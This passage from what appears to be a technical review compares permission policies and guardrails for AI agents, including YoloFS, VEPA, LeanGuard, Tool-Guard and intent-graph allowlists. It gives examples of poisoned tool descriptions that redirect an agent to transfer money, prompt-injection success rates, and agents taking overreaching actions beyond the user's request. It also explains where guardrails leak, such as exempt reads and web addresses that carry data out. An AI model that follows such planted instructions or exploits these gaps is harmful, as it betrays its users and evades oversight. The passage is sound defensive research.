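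YoloFS asks for permission less often because it holds all file changes in a separate area until the user reviews and accepts them. The agent can therefore edit or delete files without permission and undo its own mistakes. Reading a password file can't be undone, so YoloFS has to ask before the agent reads one. Zhong and colleagues tested the separate area with 11 routine-looking commands that secretly deleted or overwrote files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight cases. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, but they were still held for the user's review. This works only for files on the disk, so the file system can't undo an email the agent has sent.

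On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 answers to permission prompts per task and completed 99% of the tasks. Without YoloFS, it needed 0.9 answers per task and completed 98%. Gemini's command-line agent completed only 75%, mostly because its policy denied access outside the project folder instead of prompting the user. An automated script answered every prompt by allowing the action, and it opted out of future prompts when possible. The results therefore show how often the agents asked for permission, but not whether people would answer well.

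### What people approve when an agent asks

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) measured the answers of 113 people who lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, Yan's term for actions that go beyond what the user asked for.

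Each participant used one of three designs. In the first, participants allowed or denied each action. In the second, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight run and sent ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. In the third, participants set standing rules before the day began by choosing allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

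| Design | Participants | Questions per person | Overreaching actions approved when shown | Overreaching actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| Automatic review | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 166 of 308 (54%) |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |

Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than asking every time (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed nearly all the required actions and felt similarly in control under all three designs.

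The rules participants chose explain part of the result. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Participants were therefore asked about most overreaching actions, and they approved 133 of the 199 they saw. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Even for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule would have blocked two overreaching actions and nothing that the day's tasks required, but participants couldn't know this when they wrote the rule.

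Yan's data also allow a rough comparison between people's answers and silence. If nobody had answered the questions that the standing rules produced, and the system had treated silence as a denial, it would have blocked 230 of the 245 overreaching actions, or 94%. Denying after a timeout is a strong safeguard mainly because it blocks so many actions of every kind. It would also have blocked 193 of the 385 required actions, including 11 that "never" rules blocked anyway.

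The approval rates in the table are not fully comparable. Under standing rules, participants saw an overreaching action only if they had chosen ask for its category, so the rates exclude participants who had chosen never or allow for that category. The last column avoids this problem because it includes every overreaching action. Yan's study can't explain why people with standing rules approved more.

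The groups were also not fully random, because the study first assigned participants to the designs at random and then recruited more people only for standing rules, where the group was small. The later recruits didn't create the effect, since the differences were larger among the 94 participants from the random phase: 25.0 points compared with asking every time (9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 compared with automatic review (4.4 to 33.5). However, only 16 of those 94 had used standing rules.

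It is less clear how serious these approvals were. The overreaching actions included a $12 travel insurance policy, a $25 airport lounge pass and a call to the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 participants who were asked about the call under their standing rules approved it, and many real users would welcome it. Excluding the call, the approval rate was still 61% under standing rules, compared with 32% among participants who judged every action. Other actions were more intrusive, such as reading private messages or posting publicly about the trip, but participants could not lose money or privacy in the simulation.

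An approval is a false permit only if the user should have refused, and the fact that an action goes beyond the task doesn't prove that. Participants' own earlier answers are a better guide. Before the simulated day, each participant judged eight short examples similar to the later actions. Under standing rules, participants later faced 56 questions about overreaching actions that matched an example they had marked "never". They approved the action in 24 of these cases. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have paid less attention.

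A model that abstains exactly when it should can't prevent errors by the person who then decides. In the automatic review, the model sent every overreaching action to a person and let only required ones run, but people approved nearly half of the overreaching actions.

### The actions outside Yan's four categories

Five of the 18 actions, such as searching the inbox and adding the trip to a calendar, belonged to none of the four categories. The study's standing-rules design permitted uncovered actions by default, so these five ran automatically. The default could not cause errors here because the day's tasks required all five actions, so the experiment provides no evidence about harmful actions that fit no category.

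Yan also built a working proxy that checks each call between the agent and its tools. It uses the opposite default, asking the user when no rule covers a tool. With this default, study participants would have answered about 15.9 questions each instead of 10.9. That would have removed most of the saving over asking about all 18 actions.

To categorise tools for the proxy, a language model reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs and assigns labels such as "send" or "delete". If several rules apply, the strictest takes precedence. Three people labelled 120 tools to test the model, and Yan used 20 of those to refine its instructions. On the other 100, the model's main label matched the human one for 90%, and its full set of action labels matched for 69%.

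Yan then simulated a never rule for each type of action. The mapper's mistakes let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have left alone. The proxy can reduce such errors by asking the user when the model reports a confidence below 0.6. This lowered the share that could pass without review from 14% to 11% and raised unnecessary questions or blocks from 4% to 7%. The effect was small because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold. Most of the mapper's mistakes had confidence scores of at least 0.6, and an engine that abstains only when confidence is low doesn't catch those.

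The mapper also labels each tool once rather than labeling each call, so a tool that can both read and delete files gets the same labels whether the agent is opening a report or erasing it. When Yan ran the mapper ten times on each of ten difficult tools, five tools received different action labels across runs.

### Turning answers into rules

Each answer is also evidence for a new rule. In Claude Code, a user who picks "Yes, and don't ask again" for a test command creates an allow rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. The option appears only if the prompt can show everything it would allow, and an approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. AgentScope proposes a rule with each question and adds it if the user accepts. In the office, one approval to publish reports could become a permanent rule this way, and that rule would be correct.

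An approval is weaker evidence if people approve out of habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to agents' requests. They recommend that systems not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may reflect fatigue. They also recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. If the manager refuses to let the agent publish the budget, the agent can't tell from that alone whether publishing reports would be acceptable.

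A learner can respond to this uncertainty by collecting more answers before it uses any rule to make decisions. For example, *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with no rules, so at first it abstains on every action, and it learns from feedback on past decisions.

VEPA represents each action as a *typed event*, a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each field takes values from a fixed list. Some come directly from the log, and a language model fills in the rest, with instructions to enter "unknown" if the text doesn't settle the matter. A rule combines conditions on these fields with a decision, for example:

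> If the data is confidential and the recipient is external, deny.

If no active rule matches an event, VEPA abstains.

After each batch of feedback, VEPA revises its rules in four steps:

1. It gathers the events that the current rules got wrong or left undecided, and those they got right.
2. A language model proposes edits. It can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split a rule in two, or merge two rules into one.
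3. A program without a language model checks that every rule uses valid fields and values, and that no permit rule overlaps with a deny rule.
4. VEPA scores each remaining candidate on how well it repairs the errors and how well it preserves the correct decisions. After up to 30 proposals, it chooses the policy whose lower score is highest.

If one candidate scores 0.9 for repairs and 0.6 for preserving correct decisions, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8, VEPA picks the second.

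The overlap check covers every event the fields can express, including events that have never occurred. Suppose the office has a rule that permits sharing reports, and the model proposes another that denies sharing confidential data. A confidential report would match both. An engine using deny-overrides would keep both rules and deny the request, but VEPA rejects the proposal and returns the confidential report to the model as a counterexample. The model might then limit the permit rule to reports marked public. A report whose status is unknown would match neither rule, and VEPA would abstain.

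VEPA treats "unknown" as an ordinary value, so a rule that permits sharing when the data is *not* confidential also matches data of unknown status, and VEPA permits the sharing instead of abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues therefore require the model to exclude "unknown" explicitly when it writes such a rule.

### How much evidence a rule needs

A rule that passes these checks still has no effect until it has enough evidence. VEPA looks at all past feedback on events that the rule matches and counts *s*, the cases in which the feedback agrees with the rule, and *c*, the cases in which it disagrees. It then estimates the rule's unknown error rate *q* with Bayes' theorem. Before any evidence, every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Afterwards, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution:

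> q ~ Beta(1 + c, 1 + s)

A rule becomes active when the probability that its error rate *q* exceeds a limit τ is no more than δ. In the experiments, τ was 0.05 and δ was 0.5, so a rule could become active once there was at least a 50% chance that its error rate was 5% or lower.

Suppose VEPA proposes the rule "permit publishing reports", and the manager has agreed every time so far. With no disagreements, the formula is simple:

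> probability that q exceeds τ = (1 − τ)^(s + 1)

After 12 approvals the result is 0.95¹³, or 0.513, which is still too high. After 13 it is 0.95¹⁴, or 0.488, and the rule becomes active. One refusal would suspend the rule until it had about 32 approvals, and a second refusal would raise the requirement to about 51.

τ and δ can differ between permit and deny rules, so the engine can hold permit rules to a stricter standard. The table applies the formula to a rule with no disagreements.

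| Highest acceptable error rate (τ) | Acceptable chance of exceeding it (δ) | Agreeing cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 13 |
| 5% | 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 50% | 68 |
| 1% | 5% | 298 |

An office could use the first row for deny rules and the last for permit rules. A new prohibition would take effect after 13 cases and a new permission after 298, and until then the action would go to the next judge. If that judge is the manager, this much caution means asking them hundreds of questions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest separate standards when false permits are more harmful, but their experiments used the same values for both kinds of rule, so the benefit is untested.

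Nguyen and colleagues chose lenient values so that the policy would grow even with little feedback. A rule that has just become active after 13 cases has a 49% chance of being wrong more than 5% of the time, and a 23% chance of being wrong more than 10% of the time. They acknowledge that these figures understate the risk, because VEPA may test a rule on the same examples used to create it.

The calculation also assumes that future actions resemble past ones. Thirteen approvals to read drafts would count as 13 cases in favour of "permit reading any folder", although none of them involves the personnel folder. If the log contained 32 such approvals and one refusal to read personnel, the broad rule would still meet the standard and permit the request that the manager refused. The search for better edits may find a narrower rule first, but the evidence test does not require one. Rhapsody checks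 the groups within a rule separately to guard against this kind of error.

Approvals that everyone gives without thinking would also pass the test, which protects against disagreement in the feedback. If VEPA pooled the answers of Yan's standing-rules group, the 31 approvals of the call to the airport would be more than enough for a permit rule. The travel insurance would not qualify, since 12 of 31 participants refused it.

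### Coverage and accuracy with a language model as fallback

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent runs from ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench. VEPA decided each batch before receiving feedback on half of its events. By the final batch, its active rules covered about 80% of events on ASSEBench-Safety, 89% on ASSEBench-Security and 88% on ATBench.

The researchers measured accuracy with *F1*, a score between 0 and 1. For denials, it combines the share of the system's denials that were correct with the share of events calling for denial that the system denied. They calculated F1 the same way for permitting and averaged the two scores. On the events that its rules covered, VEPA scored 0.81 on ASSEBench-Safety and 0.76 on ATBench, ahead of the best alternative by 0.02 and 0.09. On a mixture of all three benchmarks, it scored 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative,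 LiSA, which stores its lessons as text for a language model to apply. When the researchers reversed 10% of the feedback at random, VEPA's score fell to 0.81, and the best alternative scored 0.77.

These comparisons leave out the events on which VEPA abstained, which may well have been harder. The average also counts the two kinds of error equally, so a score of 0.86 could include many false permits or very few. A separate test on the mixture included every event and counted abstentions as errors. Removing the evidence test lowered the score by 0.03, even though more rules were active and VEPA abstained less. Removing the program that checks the proposed edits lowered it by 0.13.

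In the full system, a small language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, decides the events that no active rule covers. It receives the event and the current policy, and it can't overrule an active rule. On the mixture of benchmarks, this hybrid of rules and model scored higher than every alternative from the second batch onwards. The model decides every event at the start, when there are no active rules. If the rules covered as many events as VEPA's did by the end on the separate benchmarks, the model would still decide between 11% and 20% of them.

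The rules always give the same answer for the same typed event, but the model that fills in the fields and the fallback model aren't guaranteed to be consistent. In these tests, the fallback model also had to either permit or deny, so it couldn't refer a doubtful case to a person. An office that let it ask a manager would have to decide what happens when the manager doesn't reply. Without that option, the office would still need a default for when the model is unavailable.

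## How the default changes test results

VEPA's main accuracy scores leave out the events on which it abstained, but a deployed policy engine has to answer every request. Testers can instead count uncovered actions as denied or as permitted, and the same rules may get very different scores depending on which default they choose.

### Error rates, coverage and task results

A test needs a correct answer for every action. Call an action *harmful* if the policy should deny it and *benign* if the policy should permit it. Three figures then describe the policy:

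> false permit rate = harmful actions permitted / all harmful actions
>
> false denial rate = benign actions denied / all benign actions
>
> coverage = actions that at least one rule decides / all actions

Each error rate has its own denominator, so adding benign actions to the test doesn't change the false permit rate. Adding them can change accuracy, which is the share of all actions decided correctly. If 1% of the test actions are harmful, a policy that permits everything is 99% accurate and has a false permit rate of 100%.

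Tests of whole agents usually report two other figures:

> task completion = harmless tasks completed / harmless tasks attempted
>
> attack success = attacks that achieve the attacker's goal / attacks attempted

Task completion depends on the agent as well as the policy. A task may need many calls, and a single false denial can stop it. If a policy wrongly denies 5% of benign calls and the errors are independent, a task with ten calls has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one denial. Task completion may fall by less, since the agent can sometimes find another way to finish the task.

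Attack success can be low even when the policy permits everything. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) describes a pilot with GPT-5.2 and no defence. The planted instructions reached the agent in all 20 runs, but it never followed them.

An attack can also succeed without a false permit. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks tool calls against policies in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one set of tests, 289 attacks succeeded although the system had not let through any call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's replies, such as a misreported bill, and a policy for tool calls doesn't check replies.

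### One hundred test actions

Suppose a test of the office agent contains 100 actions, of which 70 are benign and 30 harmful. The rules decide 80 of them.

| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| A rule permits the action | 57 | 2 |
| A rule denies the action | 3 | 18 |
| No rule matches | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 |

The results depend on what happens to the 20 uncovered actions.

| Uncovered actions | False denial rate | False permit rate | Accuracy |
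|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3/60 = 5.0% | 2/20 = 10.0% | 75/80 = 93.8% |
| Default deny | 13/70 = 18.6% | 2/30 = 6.7% | 85/100 = 85.0% |
| Default permit | 3/70 = 4.3% | 12/30 = 40.0% | 85/100 = 85.0% |

Leaving out the uncovered actions gives the highest accuracy, but no deployed engine would skip them. The two defaults an engine could actually use have the same accuracy, but one permits 2 of the 30 harmful actions and the other permits 12.

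Default deny also has a lower false permit rate than the rules achieve on the actions they cover, but only because the test adds ten harmful actions that the default refuses. A policy with no rules would have a false permit rate of 0% under default deny, so the false permit rate means little without the false denial rate.

The same calculation works for any test. Let c_b and c_h be the fractions of benign and harmful actions that the rules cover, and let d and p be the rules' false denial and false permit rates on those actions.

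> Default deny: false denial rate = c_b × d + (1 − c_b), false permit rate = c_h × p
>
> Default permit: false denial rate = c_b × d, false permit rate = c_h × p + (1 − c_h)

Switching from default deny to default permit lowers the false denial rate by 1 − c_b and raises the false permit rate by 1 − c_h, where c_b and c_h are the fractions of benign and harmful actions that the rules cover. In the example, the rules cover about 86% of the benign actions and 67% of the harmful ones, so the changes are 14.3 and 33.3 percentage points. Both changes depend only on coverage, regardless of how accurate the rules are. They can't be calculated from the overall coverage of 80%, because that figure combines benign and harmful actions.

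A person or a language model could instead decide the actions that the policy doesn't cover. If that reviewer wrongly refused two of the ten benign ones and wrongly approved three of the ten harmful ones, the overall rates would be 5/70 = 7.1% for wrongful refusals and 5/30 = 16.7% for wrongful approvals.

### Random splits and held-out tools

The gap between the defaults also depends on how testers choose the test actions. A common method is to set aside a random part of the log, learn the policy from the rest, and test it on that part. Very few of the test actions then use tools that are absent from the training data. If testers set aside 20% of the calls and a tool has n calls in the log, the chance that the tool in a given test call is absent from the training data is about 0.2ⁿ⁻¹. That is 20% for a tool with two calls and 0.16% for a tool with five.

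Testers can instead hold out whole tools. In the office, they would remove every publishing request from the training log and use them all in the test. Rules that name individual tools would then cover none of these requests, so the default would apply to all of them. The table shows how test results change as the uncovered share of benign and harmful actions rises, for a policy that wrongly denies 5% of covered benign actions and wrongly permits 10% of covered harmful ones.

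| Uncovered share | Default deny: false denials | Default deny: false permits | Default permit: false denials | Default permit: false permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% | 9.8% | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 28.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In a typical random split, the policy's rules leave 2% of test cases uncovered, so the choice of default hardly seems to matter. When whole tools are held out, the default determines the result for every test case involving those tools, unless the policy has rules general enough to cover a new tool, such as the office's rule about confidential folders. Holding out tools would therefore also test how well such rules generalise.

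Holding out tools exaggerates how often new ones appear in practice. Learning the policy from earlier months and testing it on later ones gives a better estimate. The two tests measure different things, and an office could run both.

Published tests often don't test policies on unfamiliar kinds of work. Shavit holds out 76 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, but the model that plans each task receives the full list of tools. The policy miners' tests on sparse logs held back individual requests from the same organisation. ActGov's transfer tests come closer because they used a benchmark with different kinds of task, and its policies completed far fewer tasks there.

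The rules may also cover every action in a test because the same people wrote both. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three versions of a policy: a logic program, ordinary hand-written code and a language model with written instructions. All three made the right decision in all 20 scenarios, but Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios together with the rules.

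Removing some of the guidance produced mostly opposite errors in the two versions. Without its rules about combinations of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then using the network, the hand-written code wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. It still checked each step separately, so in effect it permitted dangerous sequences by default. The language model, without its explicit rules and list of risky combinations, made four false denials and one false permit.

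### The minimum a test should report

A reader can work out how a policy would behave under either default if the testers publish the following figures, shown here for the 100 actions.

| | Benign actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60/70 (85.7%) | 20/30 (66.7%) |
| Errors on covered actions | 3/60 (5.0%) | 2/20 (10.0%) |
| Errors on uncovered actions, default deny | 10/10 (100%) | 0/10 (0%) |
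| Errors on uncovered actions, default permit | 0/10 (0%) | 10/10 (100%) |
| Errors on all actions, default deny | 13/70 (18.6%) | 2/30 (6.7%) |
| Errors on all actions, default permit | 3/70 (4.3%) | 12/30 (40.0%) |

The two rows for uncovered actions are informative when a person or model decides these cases, whereas a fixed default always gets all of one group right and all of the other wrong. In one of Shavit's tests, a second language model reviewed calls that the first check had flagged. It released 23 of 73 benign calls, correcting those false denials, and only 1 of 238 malicious ones. A single accuracy score for the whole system would not have shown this difference.

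Testers should report counts as well as percentages. AgentGuardian's research assistant made no false permits in ten violations, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 26% at 95% confidence. Testers should also state how they chose the test actions and whether the test included tools that were absent from training.

### Allowlists against blocklists

The most direct comparison comes from *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents to their intended jobs. An allowlist describes what an agent may help with, and a blocklist describes what it must refuse. The 2,000 test messages include users' requests and agents' replies for four agents, which cover office work, Slack, banking and travel. The guardrail should approve 1,004 of the messages and block the other 996.

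| Guidance | Wrongly approved | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 249 of 996 (25.0%) | 37 of 1,004 (3.7%) |
| Allowlist | 99 (9.9%) | 37 (3.7%) |
| Refined allowlist | 47 (4.7%) | 36 (3.6%) |
| Blocklist | 488 (49.0%) | 87 (8.7%) |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 20 (2.0%) | 82 (8.2%) |

The comparison changes more than the default, so the apparent clear win for default deny may not be due to the default alone. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, applies the lists by interpreting each message. An exact-match blocklist could block only what someone had put on it, but this one wrongly blocked more than twice as many legitimate messages as the allowlist did, presumably because the model applied some entries too broadly. The guardrail also checks only messages, so it could miss a harmful tool call between a harmless request and a harmless reply.

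Most of the blocklist's errors involved off-topic messages. It caught 87.2% of the attacks but only 14.5% of the off-topic messages, many of which would have been legitimate requests to one of the other agents. Nobody can list everything a banking agent shouldn't discuss, which is the usual weakness of a blocklist.

Whether an off-topic message should count as harmful is up to the agent's owner. Pal and colleagues note that some companies want their agents to answer off-topic questions. If the test counted all 496 off-topic messages as legitimate and every decision stayed the same, the refined allowlist would wrongly block 500 of 1,500 messages (33%) and the blocklist 159 (11%). This recount is approximate because 52 of the off-topic messages came from a collection of malicious requests, but it still reverses the ranking on false denials.

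Pal and colleagues show the same effect with 180 mixed messages, each combining a legitimate request with a forbidden one. The guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The share of legitimate messages wrongly blocked stays at 3.6% if mixed messages should be blocked, but rises to 17.1% if they should be approved for their legitimate part.

Pal and colleagues prefer the refined allowlist to both lists together because it made fewer errors, 83 compared with 102. But the combination wrongly approved 27 fewer messages and wrongly blocked 46 more. If wrongly approving a message is twice as bad as wrongly blocking one, the combination is better.

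The researchers had refined the allowlist by studying errors on the same messages they used to test it. To check the improvement, they split the benchmark, refined the list on one half and tested it on the other. The refined list let through 4.8% of the messages it should have blocked in the second half, while the original list let through 11.0% in the first. The improvement therefore wasn't just memorisation, but both halves covered the same four agents, so it may not carry over to others.

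### Flipping a validator's default

In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that appears to show the default makes little difference. They study attacks in which someone hides an instruction in one tool's description to make the agent misuse another tool. The description of a tool for checking a bank balance might tell the agent to transfer money first.

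The Tool-Guard defence has a language model check every call before it runs. The model checks first whether the tool fits the user's task, then whether the arguments look suspicious. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard puts the tool on a separate list. It then has the agent plan again, considering each list without seeing the other, so that a poisoned description on one list can't affect the choice of tools from the other.

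Under the default instructions for both checks, the model should assume that a tool fits the task unless it is completely unrelated, and that arguments are safe unless they show clear signs of an attack. Shi and colleagues reversed both assumptions in a test with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, and attack success with Tool-Guard stayed close to zero.

Those defaults work differently from a policy engine's. The validator examines every call, so in a sense its coverage is complete, and its default only guides its answer when a case is unclear. A policy engine applies its default to every uncovered action without examining it. Suppose the manager has just asked the office agent to publish a report, and no rule covers publishing. A validator can approve the call whatever its default is, but an engine set to default deny refuses it.

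The test was also unlikely to show a large difference. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded only about 10% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, and the example that Shi and colleagues print, a transfer to an account named EVIL123456789, is probably easy for a model to reject. The experiment suggests that the validator's instructions have little effect on how it judges blatant attacks, but it doesn't show how to treat actions that nobody has examined.

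### A tool allowlist and finer checks

Shavit measured how much security a plain list of tools provides and how much further checks add. For each task, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools and writes a plan, called an *intent graph*, before the agent sees any outside text. The plan names the tools the task needs. It can also limit their arguments, for example to a recipient the user named, and require some steps to come before others. Ordinary code then checks each tool call the agent makes against the plan.

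The simplest version is default deny, which blocks every tool the plan leaves out. The other versions flag calls with the wrong arguments and block calls made out of order. Some versions skip all checks for *local reads*, which are calls that only look up the user's own data. Shavit applied the checks to recorded runs of an older GPT-4o agent, in which 45.7% of attacks had succeeded.

| Checks | Local reads | Attack success | Harmless tasks with a flag or block | Harmless tasks with a block |
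|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | checked | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tool allowlist | exempt | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Allowlist and argument limits | checked | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Allowlist and argument limits | exempt | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |
| All checks, including order | checked | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| All checks, including order | exempt | 2.0% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

The allowlist alone provides most of the protection. When it blocks a harmless task, the reason is almost always that the plan omitted a tool the task needed. The plans included 91.5% of the calls in harmless runs, but they included every call in only 84.9% of those runs. At least 15.1% of the tasks therefore needed a tool that the plan lacked, and the allowlist blocked 16.2% of the tasks.

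Exempting local reads amounts to default permit for 44 of the 69 tools. The exemption almost halved the number of tasks the allowlist blocked and did not change attack success. Shavit reasons that a planted instruction to read something does no harm until the agent writes or sends something, and the checks still apply to those calls. The tool that fetches web pages was not exempt because a web address can itself carry data out. Exempting it as well raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8% with all the checks on.

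The result depends on which step the checks must catch to stop an attack. In the table, an attack counts as stopped if the checks catch its first harmful call other than a local read. If they had to catch the first malicious call of any kind, exempting local reads would raise the allowlist's attack success from 10.2% to 17.8%. The stricter count suits an office where the agent shouldn't read the personnel folder at all.

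The table also counts flagged calls as stopped in the attack success column but counts flagged harmless calls as allowed in the last column. Shavit says the allowlist with argument limits and exempt reads blocks 8.8% of harmless tasks at 4.3% attack success. Both figures can be right only if a reviewer correctly resolves every flag. If flagged calls are automatically denied, the allowlist blocks 25.4% of harmless tasks at the same attack success rate.

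Shavit acknowledges that replaying old runs assumes a blocked attack never succeeds by another route and a blocked harmless task always fails. AgentDojo's own tool filter, which has a model choose the relevant tools before the agent starts, gives some idea of how live results can differ from replayed ones. In live runs with the same agent, attack success fell to 6.5% while task completion was 69.7%, slightly above the 67.1% without a defence. The replay estimate of task completion for Shavit's similar allowlist was 60.1%. An agent that knows from the start which tools it has may plan around the missing ones.

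### What denial costs

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is designed so that an assistant can't succeed by refusing everything. A simulated customer tries to talk a shop's assistant into something the shop's policy forbids, such as issuing a new gift card to an outside email address without approval. In many conversations, the customer then gives up and asks for something the policy allows. The assistant fails if it calls a forbidden tool or if the shop's database doesn't end in the correct state, so it also fails if it refuses the permitted request.

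The resulting failure rate combines false permits with failures to help. A second measure, *paired selective trustworthiness*, also uses separate conversations with harmless requests similar to each attack:

> trustworthiness = average over all attacks of (r × c)

Here r is 1 if the assistant handled the attack safely and explicitly refused the forbidden request, and 0 otherwise, and c is the share of the matching harmless tasks that it completed. An assistant that refuses every attack but completes only half of the matching tasks scores 50%, and one that completes none scores 0%.

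Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two defences with six assistants. Tool-Guard, which is unrelated to Shi and colleagues' system of the same name, uses fixed checks based on the shop's policy. Policy-Guard uses a language model to review each call that would change the database.

| Defence | Average failure rate under attack | Average trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Tool-Guard (fixed checks) | 30.9% | 63.3% |
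| Policy-Guard (model review) | 29.9% | 56.8% |

Policy-Guard fails slightly less often under attack than the fixed checks. But it barely raises trustworthiness above the level with no defence, and it lowered trustworthiness for two of the six assistants. Both defences also permit some calls by default. The fixed checks can miss a violation that is apparent only from the conversation, and Policy-Guard lets a call through when its reviewing model returns an error.

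LeanGuard, by contrast, denies any call without a matching permit, and any call where missing or malformed data prevent it from evaluating a relevant rule. Sankar and colleagues tested it on two benchmarks with five Qwen models, and the denials hurt results far more on one benchmark than on the other.

On τ²-bench, a set of customer service tasks, the policies contained permits for every tool the agents were supposed to use. Task completion fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when LeanGuard explained its denials, a difference that could be due to chance. On DTap, a collection of attacks and harmless tasks, the agents had authority to read but not to change anything. The success rate of attacks made directly by the user fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

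The DTap results for different kinds of work suggest that tasks failed mainly because agents lacked the authority to make changes. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and their completion rate stayed at about 75% while direct attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Completion fell from 66.6% to zero in travel and from 86.7% to zero in finance. Sankar and colleagues therefore describe the absence of successful attacks in some areas as an upper limit on the protection that a more useful policy would offer.

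LeanGuard also stopped 5,792 calls on DTap because it couldn't determine their effects. Nearly half were general shell commands, which can do almost anything. These denials may not account for much of the lost work. Sankar and colleagues took the 1,918 harmless cases that succeeded only without LeanGuard and classified each by LeanGuard's first intervention.

| First intervention | Harmless cases lost |
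|---|---|
| Refused to register a patient | 992 |
| Refused a change for lack of authority or approval | 810 |
| Couldn't determine the call's effect | 67 |
| Other missing or invalid information | 36 |
| None, so the difference was due to chance | 13 |

Unknown effects were the first obstacle in only 3.5% of the lost cases. They may block more cases than that, since a task that failed early for lack of authority might later have needed a shell command. In finance, where many trades specified no price, unknown effects accounted for 60 of the 149 lost cases. Missing authority is still the best place for an administrator to start recovering the lost work. Much of it, such as permission to make a booking the customer has requested, is missing because nobody granted it in the test.

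### Counting a middle verdict as "allow"

Many policies can return verdicts between permit and deny, and a test with only two outcomes has to count each of these as one or the other. Besides its runtime checks, ToolGuardian decides whether an agent's owner should install a tool. It can admit the tool, admit it with a warning, admit it with restrictions or reject it. Ravindran and Deochake tested it on eight benign and eight malicious tools, and counted every verdict except "reject" as permission.

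The logic program scored best when it had each tool's description, a record of its system calls and its observed behaviour in a trial run. It rejected six of the eight malicious tools and gave the other two, and all eight benign tools, a middle verdict, so it admitted no tool without restrictions. When it also received an analysis of the source code, it rejected seven malicious tools and two benign ones, and gave the other seven middle verdicts.

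The accuracy of these decisions depends on the conversion. Ravindran and Deochake report the figures in the first row, and the other two rows are recounts of the same verdicts.

| Middle verdicts | Without source code | With source code |
|---|---|---|
| Count as permit | 14/16 = 88% | 13/16 = 81% |
| Count as deny | 8/16 = 50% | 8/16 = 50% |
| Left out | 6/6 = 100% | 7/9 = 78% |

For the version without source code, counting a middle verdict as permission gives a false permit rate of 25% and no false denials. Counting it as denial gives no false permits and a false denial rate of 100%. If the test leaves these verdicts out, the program makes no mistakes but decides only six of the sixteen tools (37.5% coverage).

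The right conversion depends on what the restrictions prevent. One of the malicious tools sends database records to an outside server. If a restriction cut off its network access, admitting the tool would do little harm, and counting the verdict as a false permit would be too severe. A restriction that only added a log entry would not stop the records from leaving. Ravindran and Deochake didn't run the tools under their restrictions, so the test can't show which of the three scores is most accurate.

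## Choosing a default for new agent actions

The better default depends on how often each option would produce a false permit or a false denial, and on how much harm each error would do.

### The break-even point

Let q be the chance that an uncovered action should be denied, H the cost of a false permit and B the cost of a false denial. The average cost of each default is then:

> permitting: q × H
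>
> denying: (1 − q) × B

Denying is cheaper when qH is greater than (1 − q)B, which rearranges to:

> q > B / (B + H)

If the two errors are equally bad, the break-even point is 50%. If a false permit is 100 times as bad as a false denial, the break-even point falls to 1/101, or about 1%. An office could then be right to deny every uncovered action even if its manager would allow 98 out of 100 of them. Outside access control, *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same threshold to decide whether to approve a production capability that might fail.

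### When asking is worth the cost

Asking a person incurs a loss A each time, mainly because it interrupts them. The person may also approve an action that should be refused, with probability a, or refuse one that should be allowed, with probability r.

> asking: A + q × a × H + (1 − q) × r × B

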